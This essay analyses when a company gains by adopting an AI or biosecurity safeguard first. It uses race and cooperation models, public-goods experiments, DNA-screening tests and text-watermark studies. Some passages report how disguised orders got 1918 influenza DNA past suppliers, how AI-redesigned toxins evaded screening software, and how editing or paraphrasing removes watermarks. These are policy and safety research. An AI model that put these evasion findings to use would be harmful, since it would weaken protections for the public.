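Free riding can also happen along a supply chain. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, that adapts it. Each pays for its own work on performance and safety, and they share the revenue. Suppose the finished product would reach a safety level of 10 without a rule, and a regulator then requires the specialist to reach 8. The developer now knows that the product will reach 8 however little it contributes, so it does less and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. The product can end up at 8 instead of 10.

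Laufer and colleagues proved that this happens for a broad class of cost functions, but only when the required level is no higher than what the market would have produced without the requirement. Suitably strong requirements on both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can invest without fear that the other will underinvest. The model covers legal requirements, but a voluntary pledge could have a similar effect. For example, an AI company that knows its cloud provider vets every large customer may feel less need to vet its own. It would help a first mover to find out who else already provides part of the protection, and whether they will continue.

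### Going first as evidence

Hoel's model assumes that countries fully know each other's costs and benefits. If rivals are instead unsure whether a safeguard is worth having, they can learn from a first mover.

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, studied a leader who knows more than the followers and has a motive to mislead them. In a team that shares its output, everyone works too little because the others get part of the result. If one member knows that the project is unusually promising, saying so persuades nobody, since that member would want the others to work harder whatever the project was worth. Working hard first, where the others can see it, is more convincing because the effort would be wasted on a bad project. Hermalin showed that such a team can do better than one in which everyone knows the project's worth from the start.

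The same logic applies to an AI company that has tested a safeguard and knows what it costs to run. Say the cost is either 2 or 10, and the company would gain 5 if its rivals adopted the safeguard too. If it only announces that the safeguard is cheap, the rivals have no reason to believe it. If it runs the safeguard, they can infer that the cost is 2, because no company would spend 10 to gain 5.

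Brandt built a model of this kind for emissions. In it, one country can pay to find out what reductions cost, no other country can check what it learned, and costs are the same everywhere. Going first is then worthwhile, because it shows the other countries that reductions are cheap and they reduce their emissions more. Going first is less likely to be worthwhile if costs differ between countries or the first country's information is imperfect.

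The first country's cuts encourage others only if their costs are similar. If cutting emissions is cheap only for the first country, the others conclude that it will cut a lot by itself, and they do less, as in Hoel's model. So a small competitor learns very little about its own costs from a large cloud company that runs identity checks with an existing compliance department. Competitors learn more from a supplier that screens orders with a free tool, since anyone can use the same tool. Where a company can publish its evidence, as Google did when it compared readers' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text, rivals don't have to infer anything from its behaviour.

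Brandt also describes a curse of the first mover, similar to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize's value. The country that goes first tends to be the one most optimistic about how the others will respond. In the earlier example, *V* breaks even at *q* = 0.025. If the true value of *q* is 0.02 and ten companies estimate it independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.015, the highest estimate will be about 0.043 on average. The company with that estimate goes first because it expects a *V* of about +1.4, but the true *V* is −0.4. A company that finds it is the only one that thinks the moment is right should therefore lower its estimate of *q*.

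### Tipping the rest

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, looked at a case where rivals have a reason of their own to follow. Two airlines can each pay 185 per trip to screen the bags they check in. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline, which has no time to inspect transferred bags. An explosion costs 1,000. (The probabilities are absurdly high, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

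Screening costs an airline 185. If the other airline also screens, this avoids an expected loss of 200, so screening is worthwhile. If the other airline doesn't screen, the total expected cost is 285 with screening and 280 without. Screening is worth less in this case because a bag from the other airline might destroy the plane anyway. The situation is stable if both airlines screen or if neither does, but each airline pays 185 if both screen and expects to lose 280 if neither does.

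In a later paper with the same main title, *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) added a third airline that passes on more dangerous bags than the other two. Screening its own bags would cost each of the other two 85. While the third airline doesn't screen, each would pay at most 63, so neither screens. Once the third airline screens, each would pay up to 90, so both start screening.

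In their figures, the third airline expects to lose 352 per trip when nobody screens. If it is the only one to screen, its total cost rises to 390, then falls to 200 once the others join. Going first therefore costs it an extra 38 per trip until the others respond, then saves it 152 per trip compared with no screening. The other two gain 348 each, so they could afford to pay the third to go first.

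The best first mover here is the airline that puts the others at most risk, which need not be the most conscientious one. Heal and Kunreuther prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the smallest group able to tip everyone else consists of those who impose the largest risks on others, and that this group is also the cheapest to persuade. A small AI company that attracts few malicious users may therefore be a poor candidate to tip the industry.

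Tipping also requires that each participant who takes a precaution gives the others more reason to take it. A fully effective vaccine gives them less reason, because each person who gets vaccinated lowers everyone else's risk of infection. Research also gives others less reason to do their own, since they can use the results without it. Heal and Kunreuther show that tipping can't happen in either case.

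Displacement can make tipping more likely. A house with a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to the neighbours, who then have more reason to buy alarms. Heal and Kunreuther find the same effect for airlines if terrorists switch to targeting those that don't screen. A high displacement rate lowers the direct benefit of going first, but it could raise *q*.

This works only if the displaced wrongdoer harms the supplier they turn to next. A displaced burglar harms the neighbour he robs, but a careless DNA supplier earns money from a dangerous order and bears little of the harm. It has a reason to follow only if a court or the public will hold it responsible. In the two-airline example, Kunreuther and Heal calculate that an airline liable for the damage it causes to the other would be willing to pay up to 300 for screening. They doubt that liability would work well in practice, because investigators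 needed months of forensic work to trace the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. Misused DNA is also hard to trace to its maker.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Each of two companies can develop its systems responsibly or cut corners, and it chooses based on what it expects the other to do. Suppose each gets 10 if both are responsible and 4 if both cut corners. If only one is responsible, it gets 1 and the other gets 7. A company then expects to do better by being responsible if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

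Going first works well in this situation because the rival no longer has to guess what the first mover will do. It can get 10 by matching the first mover or 7 by exploiting it. But if exploiting the first mover gave it 12, the rival would do so however much it trusted the first mover. So going first helps with rivals that are afraid of being the only careful one, but by itself it won't sway rivals that gain more by exploiting a careful competitor than by matching it.

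Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation: trust, large gains when everyone cooperates, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that exploits the others, and heavy losses when nobody cooperates. In the example, a cheaper safeguard that raises the lone cooperator's payoff from 1 to 3 lowers the trust needed from 50% to 25%. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) uses USB connectors to illustrate small gains from exploitation, since a manufacturer that departs from the standard makes a plug that fits hardly anything. None of the four safeguards naturally gives companies this incentive to comply, although grant rules that require screened DNA give suppliers a similar one.

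Companies also interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that this makes cooperation easier than a model of a single choice suggests, since a company can build trust early and retaliate later. But companies can also lose trust in each other over time. If a well-known first mover abandons its safeguard, rivals may conclude that the safeguard was unaffordable or that promises in the industry mean little. This could leave *q* lower than if the company had never adopted the safeguard.

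### What it costs to slow down in a race

For a DNA supplier or a cloud company, *c* is mostly expenses and lost sales. An AI developer whose safeguard slows its work may also lose its place in the race, and the size of that loss depends on the kind of race.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assumed the most dangerous kind, where the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and *μ* is at most *en*, then with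 *n* teams

$$P(\text{disaster})=1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

When *μ* and the enmity *e* both equal 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* also covers the case where all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all leads, the risk for two teams is 67%, compared with 50% when they don't know each other's capabilities, so this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A developer well ahead of its rivals can adopt a safeguard that would make a developer with a narrow lead lose the race.

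How much a developer loses by holding back also depends on how much luck matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who can each race or pause. Racing lowers a player's safety level from 1 to 0.85 but improves its odds against a rival that pauses. When two players are level and only one races, that player has a 54% chance of winning if the paper's measure of technological uncertainty is 1, and an 82% chance if it is 0.1. Pausing while the other races therefore lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% by four percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second. People who disagree about whether a company can go first without losing too much ground may be disagreeing about how predictable AI progress is.

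In both of those models each player makes one decision, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) two companies continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety research.

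The outcome depends on the size of the risk. In one example, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. If the effective risk of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, pacing can't last. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Above 1, racing by both companies is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

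At a risk of 0.9, for instance, a small leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it gets if it never slows down. If both companies expect pacing, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety, and both are better off. So even a small loss from going first can deter a company that expects no response.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide their most capable models, because a company that cheats can build up a longer lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that information makes races more dangerous, but teams in their older model can respond to what they see only by choosing how much risk to take. Companies that can slow down, watch and speed up again can use the information to deter each other from cheating. Real developers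 adjust their plans all the time, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point.

The model assumes that both companies lose everything in a disaster, which gives each a selfish reason for caution. That is plausible for a runaway AI system, but much less so for a fraud committed with a chatbot. The model also includes only two companies, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues which found that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. However, Askell and colleagues note that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If this holds for AI, a company loses less by slowing down than the race models imply.

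### Whether caution hands the lead to the reckless

A common objection to going first is that careful developers will slow themselves down and leave the future to careless ones. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* makes this argument. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The argument rests on four premises: more capable labs improve faster, careful labs develop more slowly than reckless ones, reckless labs are more dangerous, and without regulation careful labs adopt more of any new safety methods. On these premises, new methods would widen the gap between the labs, investors would back the faster ones, and the leading lab would end up more reckless than if nobody had invented the methods.

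The race model of Armstrong and colleagues allows a rough test. Suppose two developers have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the reckless one keeps its safety level at 0.3 whatever the other does.

| Careful developer's safety level | Chance that it wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (same as its rival) | 50% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 65% |
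| 1.0 | 5% | 67% |

The objection is partly right. Raising the careful developer's caution from 0.3 to 0.5 makes everyone safer, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 makes a disaster slightly more likely, because the careful developer then hardly ever wins. However cautious it is, the risk stays below 70%, the level when both developers are reckless. The objection therefore bears on how much more careful than its rivals a developer should be, but gives it no reason to be as reckless as they are.

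The result also assumes that each gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. If a new method raises the careful developer's safety from 0.7 to 0.9 without slowing it down, the risk falls from 63% to 59%. The post's author considers the premise that caution slows labs down perhaps the weakest of the four, and concedes that better research might make safety tests less burdensome. A narrow refusal policy presumably slows development far less than a pause does.

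Partial imitation makes a large difference too. Suppose the new method slows the careful developer down, but the reckless one adopts a little of it and moves from 0.3 to 0.35. The risk is again 59%, so a small improvement in the likely winner outweighs the careful developer's lost chances. The post mentions this possibility but expects financial pressure to prevent it. It also doubts that investors and business customers would prefer safer labs, arguing that investors who cared would already be paying for more safety work. That is a fair point about investors, but customers who worry about leaked data have a more immediate interest.

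The table holds the reckless developer's behaviour fixed, but the models give different predictions of how it would change. In the version of the race where everyone's capability is known, a leader takes more care as its lead grows, so a reckless rival that pulls ahead might become more careful. This requires that the rival fear disaster and cut corners only because of the competition. The careful developer may also become less careful if it falls behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

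Fudenberg and Koh's model is also relevant to the post's claim that safety research backfires without regulation. In the model, faster progress in safety research makes pacing stable over a wider range of risks, because companies give up less growth by keeping pace with it. But this research applies to both companies, whereas the post is about methods that only careful labs use. A first mover can bring its situation closer to the model by publishing its methods and making them easy to copy.

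The objection can also be self-serving. A developer that believes it is the safest has a reason to give up almost anything to stay in front, including its own precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a related problem the Saviour's Trap and, in a preliminary analysis, attributes it to players investing different amounts in safety research. If two developers each believe they are the careful one, both will race without thinking of themselves as reckless.

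## Laboratory experiments on leaders and followers

Most of the models so far assume that rivals do whatever benefits them most. Economists have tested this by giving people real money and letting them keep it or put it into a pool the whole group shares. The players are usually students, and the experiments measure how often people follow an example when nothing forces them to.

### How many people match what others give

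In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), 44 students in Zurich played a public-goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group gained 0.6. If all four gave everything, each would end up with 32 tokens instead of the 20 they started with.

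Each student filled in a table showing how much they would give if the others gave an average of each whole number of tokens from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to give the amount set by their table, so a careless answer could cost money. Because the students played anonymously and only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation for generosity.

Half of them, 22 students, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, no matter what the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three followed other patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most of the conditional cooperators' answers were at or below the average they were responding to. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that contributions usually decline when people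 play such games repeatedly because they give a little less each round than they saw others give.

These proportions are discouraging for a safeguard that works only if every supplier adopts it. If 30% of companies free-rode whatever the others did, a first mover with three rivals would have about a 35% chance of facing no free riders, and one with nine rivals about a 4% chance. The proportions are less discouraging where each adopter adds its own share of protection, because the half who respond to others would still add protection even if the rest never adopted the safeguard.

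### What a leader adds, and what it costs

Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in *Leading-by-Example*, pooled 14 experiments in which a randomly chosen leader contributed first and the other members saw the amount before deciding. Eleven of the experiments also had groups without a leader, whose members gave 38% of their tokens on average. Having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points. The effect lasted through the 10 to 20 rounds of play, although contributions declined overall.

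Leaders gave 60% of their tokens and followers 48%. Everyone gets the same return from the common project, so the leader, who keeps fewer tokens, earns less than the followers. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Levati, Werner Güth and others, 2007) reports an experiment in Jena that used groups of four with 25 tokens a round and the same return of 0.4. According to Eisenkopf and Kölpin, members of leaderless groups gave 40% of their tokens. In groups with a fixed leader, the leader gave 61% and the followers 50%. The leader therefore earned about 30.7 tokens a round and each follower 33.6, compared with 31.0 for everyone in a group without a leader. Having a leader raised the followers' earnings but slightly lowered the leader's own.

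A little more imitation would have made leading profitable. An extra token costs the leader 0.6, and each token that the followers add in response brings the leader 0.4. With three followers, the leader breaks even if each adds half a token. The Jena leaders gave 21 percentage points more than people in leaderless groups, and their followers gave 9 points more, so each follower added about 0.45 tokens for every extra token from the leader.

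*Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, similarly found that followers gave about 79% of what the leader gave, and that leaders were usually no worse off than the average player in a group without a leader. Even so, few people were willing to lead. People deciding whether to volunteer may care less about whether leading would leave them worse off than about whether someone else will do it, since following pays better.

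Results varied a lot between experiments. In three of the eleven that compared groups with and without a leader, the groups with a leader gave somewhat less. The leader's effect also shrinks as groups grow. One of Eisenkopf and Kölpin's regressions implies a gain of about 17 percentage points in groups of three, 11 in groups of four and almost nothing in groups of six. But only two of the experiments used groups of six, and people in those groups gave about 70% or more without a leader, so a leader had less room to increase giving.

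### Volunteers, and leaders with power

How the leader is chosen also matters. *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (Rivas and Sutter, 2008) reports an experiment in which any member of a group could volunteer to lead in each round by contributing before the others. Rivas and Sutter then imposed the same sequence of leaders on other groups, where people led without having chosen to. They also tested leaders who could reward or exclude a follower, and leaders who contributed last. All the groups in the table had four members with 25 tokens each and a return of 0.4.

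| Type of group | Average contribution per member, rounds 1–16 |
|---|---|
| No leader | 10.0 |
| Randomly chosen leader, fixed | 13.1 |
| Leaders imposed in the volunteers' order | 8.7 |
| Volunteer leaders | 15.7 |
| Leader who can reward one follower | 14.2 |
| Leader who can exclude one follower for a round | 20.8 |
| Leader who contributes last | 10.9 |

Groups whose leaders volunteered gave 80% more than groups that had the same pattern of leaders imposed on them. Part of the difference may be that volunteers are more generous people who would have given more in any role. Followers may also infer more from an example when the leader chose to set it. If so, a company that adopts a safeguard because a law requires it sets a weaker example than one that adopts it freely.

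The power to exclude had the largest effect. In the next round, an excluded member kept the 25 tokens but got nothing from the project. Leaders mostly used the power against people who gave less than the others. Gürerk and colleagues found that the power to reward or punish raised contributions more than leading by example did, and that leaders with this power did not raise contributions further by also setting an example. Most first movers have no such power over their competitors, but a large buyer or research funder that insists on screened DNA has it, and an industry consortium has some if membership is worth money.

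Groups don't readily create such leaders, though. Levati reports that only a minority of groups installed a leader themselves, although groups with leaders did much better. In Rivas and Sutter's experiment, a leader needed unanimous support to continue after round 16. Of the groups whose leader could exclude others, 57% agreed to keep the leader, compared with 26% of those whose leader could only give rewards.

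Companies also differ in how much they gain from a safeguard. Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, formed groups of four in which two members got back 0.8 tokens for every token in the project and the other two got 0.4. Leaders had only a small effect, whether or not they volunteered. Low-return members who volunteered to lead did raise contributions, but their followers gave much less than they did, and low-return members volunteered less often as the game went on. Yu and Kocher think the members disagreed about what a fair contribution was. A small AI company that adopts an expensive safeguard could run into the same disagreement if it thinks larger rivals should pay more than it does and they think it should pay an equal share.

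### When the leader knows something the followers don't

In most of these experiments, everyone knew what a contribution was worth. In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) tested what happens when only the leader knows, as in Hermalin's model of leadership. They randomly paired 192 students in Nottingham, with a new partner in each of 18 rounds. Each player could take 40 pence or choose an option that paid both players the same amount, equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence.

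When each contribution is worth 30 pence to each player, a player who contributes alone gets 30 pence instead of 40, but if both contribute, each gets 60. When followers knew neither the value nor the leader's choice, leaders contributed in only 15% of these cases. When followers could see the leader's choice, leaders contributed in 75%, and total contributions over all three values rose by half.

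Followers contributed 34% of the time when they did not see the leader's choice, 81% after seeing the leader contribute, and 8% after seeing the leader decline. A well-informed company that visibly rejects a safeguard could therefore discourage rivals that might otherwise have tried it.

In this experiment, both leaders and followers earned more when the leader's choice was visible. Leaders made £11.70 on average instead of £10.10, and followers made £12.30 instead of £10.40. Followers still earned more than leaders.

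When both players knew the value, the benefit of going first disappeared. At 30 pence, followers copied only a third of the leaders' contributions, and total contributions were no higher than when neither player saw the other's decision before choosing. Potters and colleagues conclude that leading worked because it conveyed information, and that a wish to return a favour was too weak to raise contributions by itself.

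The Jena leaders, however, raised contributions even though everyone knew the return. One likely reason is that their groups stayed together for the whole experiment, so a follower who gave nothing risked losing the leader's contributions later. The Nottingham players met a new partner every round. Companies mostly face the same rivals for years, so the Jena arrangement is more realistic in this respect.

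### The slide to the lowest effort

In a weakest-link game, where the lowest contribution sets everyone's benefit, free-riding doesn't pay. People fail for a different reason, as shown by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In their large groups, 14 to 16 people each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each player's pay in dollars was

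$$0.60+0.20\times(\text{lowest number in the group})-0.10\times(\text{own number})$$

If everyone chose 7, each player earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. But a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. Hardly anyone started at 1, yet within a few rounds the lowest number in every large group was 1, and most players eventually chose it. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

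Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the players were uncertain only about each other's choices. They knew the payoffs and all preferred the outcome in which everyone chose 7, but each lowered their number because someone else might.

A leader who visibly chooses 7 removes the doubt about one player, but with these payoffs that helps little in a large group. Suppose each of the other followers will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worth the risk for a follower only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others choose 7.

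| Size of group | Confidence needed in each other player, no leader | The same, after a leader has chosen 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | none needed |
| 4 | 79% | 71% |
| 15 | 95% | 95% |

A visible first move solves the problem when there is only one rival. With three rivals, each follower still has to trust the other two, and with fourteen the leader makes almost no difference. A 2013 weakest-link experiment by Edward Cartwright and colleagues fits this pattern. Yu and Kocher report that leading by example had a limited effect on coordination in that experiment, whether or not the leaders volunteered.

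Changing the payoffs seems to work better. In a 2006 experiment by the economists Jordi Brandts and David Cooper, groups of four first played with a small reward for coordinating, and most ended up at low effort. When the reward rose, coordination improved, and a small rise worked as well as a large one. Effort mostly stayed high after the reward fell again. A higher reward that everyone knows about gives all the players a reason to move at once, which a single leader can't do. For a safeguard, this suggests that a temporary subsidy or purchasing rule might be enough, provided that suppliers prefer to keep the safeguard once the others have it.

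### From students to companies

The Nottingham result probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on generosity. Even a manager who cares only about profit can learn from what a well-informed rival does.

Conditional cooperation is a less reliable guide to how companies will behave. The students gave up a few pounds or francs of their own money, while managers spend shareholders' money and may have to justify every cost. A board is unlikely to accept fairness to a competitor as a reason for spending it. However, companies deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them practical reasons to cooperate that the Zurich students lacked.

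In these games, all the benefits also go to the players. If each of four players gets back 0.4 tokens for every token contributed, a leader who gives one more token gains 0.6 tokens when all three followers match it. But most of the benefit of DNA screening goes to the public. If each of four suppliers got back only 0.1 tokens per token contributed, the leader would lose 0.6 tokens even if the other three matched it.

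The games also leave out displacement, since a follower who keeps all 20 tokens takes no customers from the leader. And the players saw exactly how much the leader gave, while companies often can't see exactly what a leading company has done.

For these reasons, the gain of 11 to 13 percentage points in the pooled experiments measures how much more people gave on average but does not estimate *q*, the added chance that a safeguard becomes standard. A higher average may not help a weakest-link safeguard at all.

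The groups of three to six roughly match the number of leading AI developers or of the largest cloud companies. The large weakest-link groups are a closer match for DNA suppliers.

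## Tests of how well the safeguards work where they are used

Even if every supplier copied a first mover, the public would get only as much protection as the safeguard provides. In the earlier example, a company broke even if going first raised the chance of broad adoption by 2.5 percentage points, but that assumed the safeguard stops every attempt it meets. If it stops half of them, both the direct benefit and the benefit of broad adoption halve, and the company needs an increase of 8.75 points to break even. If it stops one in twenty, the company loses by going first even if doing so guarantees that every rival adopts the safeguard.

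One in twenty is roughly the rate that DNA suppliers achieved in a well-known test of their screening.

### Test orders for DNA

With FBI approval, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 DNA suppliers. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee, in testimony titled *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, that 36 of the 38 shipped DNA, together enough to make the virus three times over. An article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center says the screening practices were those of October 2023 and that the team also obtained the genetic material for the toxin ricin.

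Suppliers had several reasons to be suspicious of the orders. The buyer gave a false name, had never worked on influenza and posed as an employee of an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), the delivery address was an office without laboratory space, and only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. A supplier that checked only that the organisation existed would have let the order through.

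Thirteen of the 38 suppliers belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily. Twelve of these members shipped, as did 24 of the 25 non-members. The two groups are too small to tell apart statistically, but the result suggests that joining the consortium does not by itself make a supplier much safer.

It also changes the earlier calculations, which assumed that a supplier with screening catches 90% of bad orders. If suppliers typically caught one in thirteen, as the members did in 2023, screening by all ten suppliers in that example would stop 8% of the buyers who try only once. A single supplier with a tenth of the market and a 90% detection rate would stop slightly more, 9%, even if no other supplier screened.

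The test may understate how well screening works against a less skilled buyer, since the team knew the field and lightly disguised its orders. The suppliers broke no law by shipping. Esvelt told the senators that US rules restricted the virus but not fragments of DNA encoding it, so some companies may have recognised a fragment and considered it legal to sell. Suppliers may also have improved their screening since 2023.

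Esvelt partly blamed the lack of an authority that tells suppliers which researchers and projects are legitimate. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), based on workshops with suppliers and software developers, describes the same difficulty. When customers order a worrying sequence, the evidence they send of their legitimacy varies widely in quality, and some suppliers get so many orders that they have to automate identity checks. EBRC's suggestions include involving biosafety staff at the customer's institution and giving trusted customers a certificate for certain sequences. Both depend on the universities and companies that buy DNA, so a supplier acting alone would struggle to introduce them.

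### Toxins redesigned by AI

The check on the sequence itself may be easier to improve. In the Microsoft-led study *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer. Screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and it missed thousands of the redesigned versions.

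The team then worked with four DNA synthesis companies on a fix, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by the study's co-author Eric Horvitz. They updated the databases of threats and adjusted the software. GlobalSpec reported that the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. Nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would work, because they existed only as computer predictions.

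The 97% and the two refusals out of 38 come from different kinds of test, so comparing them doesn't show how much screening improved. Wittmann and colleagues tested software on a list of sequences, while the MIT team tested whole companies, including the staff who decide what to do about a match and whether to believe the customer. A supplier with the repaired software could still flag a dangerous order, accept a false explanation and ship it. The 97% is therefore closer to an upper limit, which a supplier would reach only if it handled every match correctly.

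Still, this kind of improvement spreads more easily than a new practice of checking customers. The repair is a best-shot good, so the four companies that helped with it benefited their rivals without having to persuade them to accept a new burden.

Keeping the rate at 97% will take further work. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins no one has created yet will be a significant challenge. EBRC recommends that suppliers and software developers keep testing their tools against AI-designed sequences.

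In January 2025, EBRC found that suppliers had no way to measure how well their own screening worked. A supplier could adopt screening in good faith and announce it without knowing whether its effectiveness was closer to 5% or 90%. By then, the US standards agency NIST had developed test sequences so that suppliers could confirm through a third party that they met a federal standard.

A broader test is in preparation. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to invent customers as well as sequences and to send the orders through companies' normal channels. The results will be anonymous, which keeps wrongdoers from learning which suppliers are lax but also keeps a supplier that does well from using its score to win over customers or rivals. If each company received its own score privately, it would at least learn whether its screening was good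 enough for others to copy.

### Watermarks after people use the text

Google DeepMind tested its SynthID-Text watermark on live Gemini traffic, and users rated marked and unmarked text about equally. Rivals therefore have little reason to fear that a watermark will make their product worse. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also published comparisons of marked and unmarked output for its own watermark, textGrain.

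But the Gemini trial measured what readers thought of the text, and a watermark is only useful if the detector can find it later. Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's detection figures from October 2026 in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. When set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and in about 95% of passages twice as long. Detection fell to 17% when someone changed a quarter of the words. It was also substantially lower for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words.

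The earlier formulas show what these rates would mean for a reader if every AI company marked its text. The table uses the earlier assumptions that AI wrote half of all texts and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of those written by people.

| Text being checked | Share of marks found | Chance of AI authorship if the detector finds a mark | Chance of AI authorship if it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
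| 400 tokens, unedited | 95% | 99% | 5% |
| 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 99% | 17% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17% | 94% | 46% |

With universal adoption, a reader could draw a fairly safe conclusion from either the presence or the absence of a mark in 300 words of unedited text. In edited text, the absence of a mark would be almost no evidence of who wrote it. The last row is nearly the same as the earlier result for unedited text when only 20% of AI text carries a mark. For a reader, then, changing a quarter of the words weakens the watermark about as much as if the companies producing the other 80% had never adopted it.

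Rewording by another AI model may be even more damaging. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, generated five texts using an open Google model with SynthID-Text. A detector from a public toolkit recognised four of the originals, but none after a different model had paraphrased or summarised them. Five texts are too few to give a rate, and the originals that passed did so narrowly. The originals scored between 0.505 and 0.527, with a cut-off of 0.52 and an expected average of about 0.5 for unmarked text. The test is weak evidence of how Google's own detector would perform on longer texts, but it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that a mark weakens as the wording changes.

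Editing also makes it harder to use watermarks to estimate how much of a large collection is AI text. Analysts can correct for missed marks only if they know the detection rate. Suppose the detector finds the mark in 80% of unedited AI texts and 17% of edited ones, and that people edited half of the AI texts. The average detection rate would be 48.5%, so an analyst who assumed 80% would underestimate the number of AI texts by about two-fifths. Trends would be more reliable than totals, as long as people's editing habits didn't change.

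Anthropic warns that Claude's watermark can appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated, so a detected mark doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text. Better detection doesn't solve this problem, and wider adoption makes it more common, because more people will correct their spelling with a model that leaves a mark. A teacher who treated every mark as proof of cheating would accuse some students who had written their own essays.

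Some tools can judge whether a single text is AI-written without a watermark. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors that look for typical features of AI writing. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never mistook AI text for human text or the reverse. It was nearly as accurate on passages under 50 words and on text that other software had reworded to seem human. It was the only detector to keep false accusations at or below 0.5% without losing much of its ability to detect AI text.

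These results are from August 2025, and such a detector has to keep up with each new model, whereas the owner of a watermark controls the signal. But the detector works on text from companies that never agreed to watermark it. If it keeps working, universal watermarking would add much less to a teacher's or editor's ability to judge a text, and *H*, the further harm avoided if a safeguard becomes standard, would be smaller than an estimate based only on the watermark's detection rate. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) covers both methods, along with metadata, logs and marks in a text's structure.

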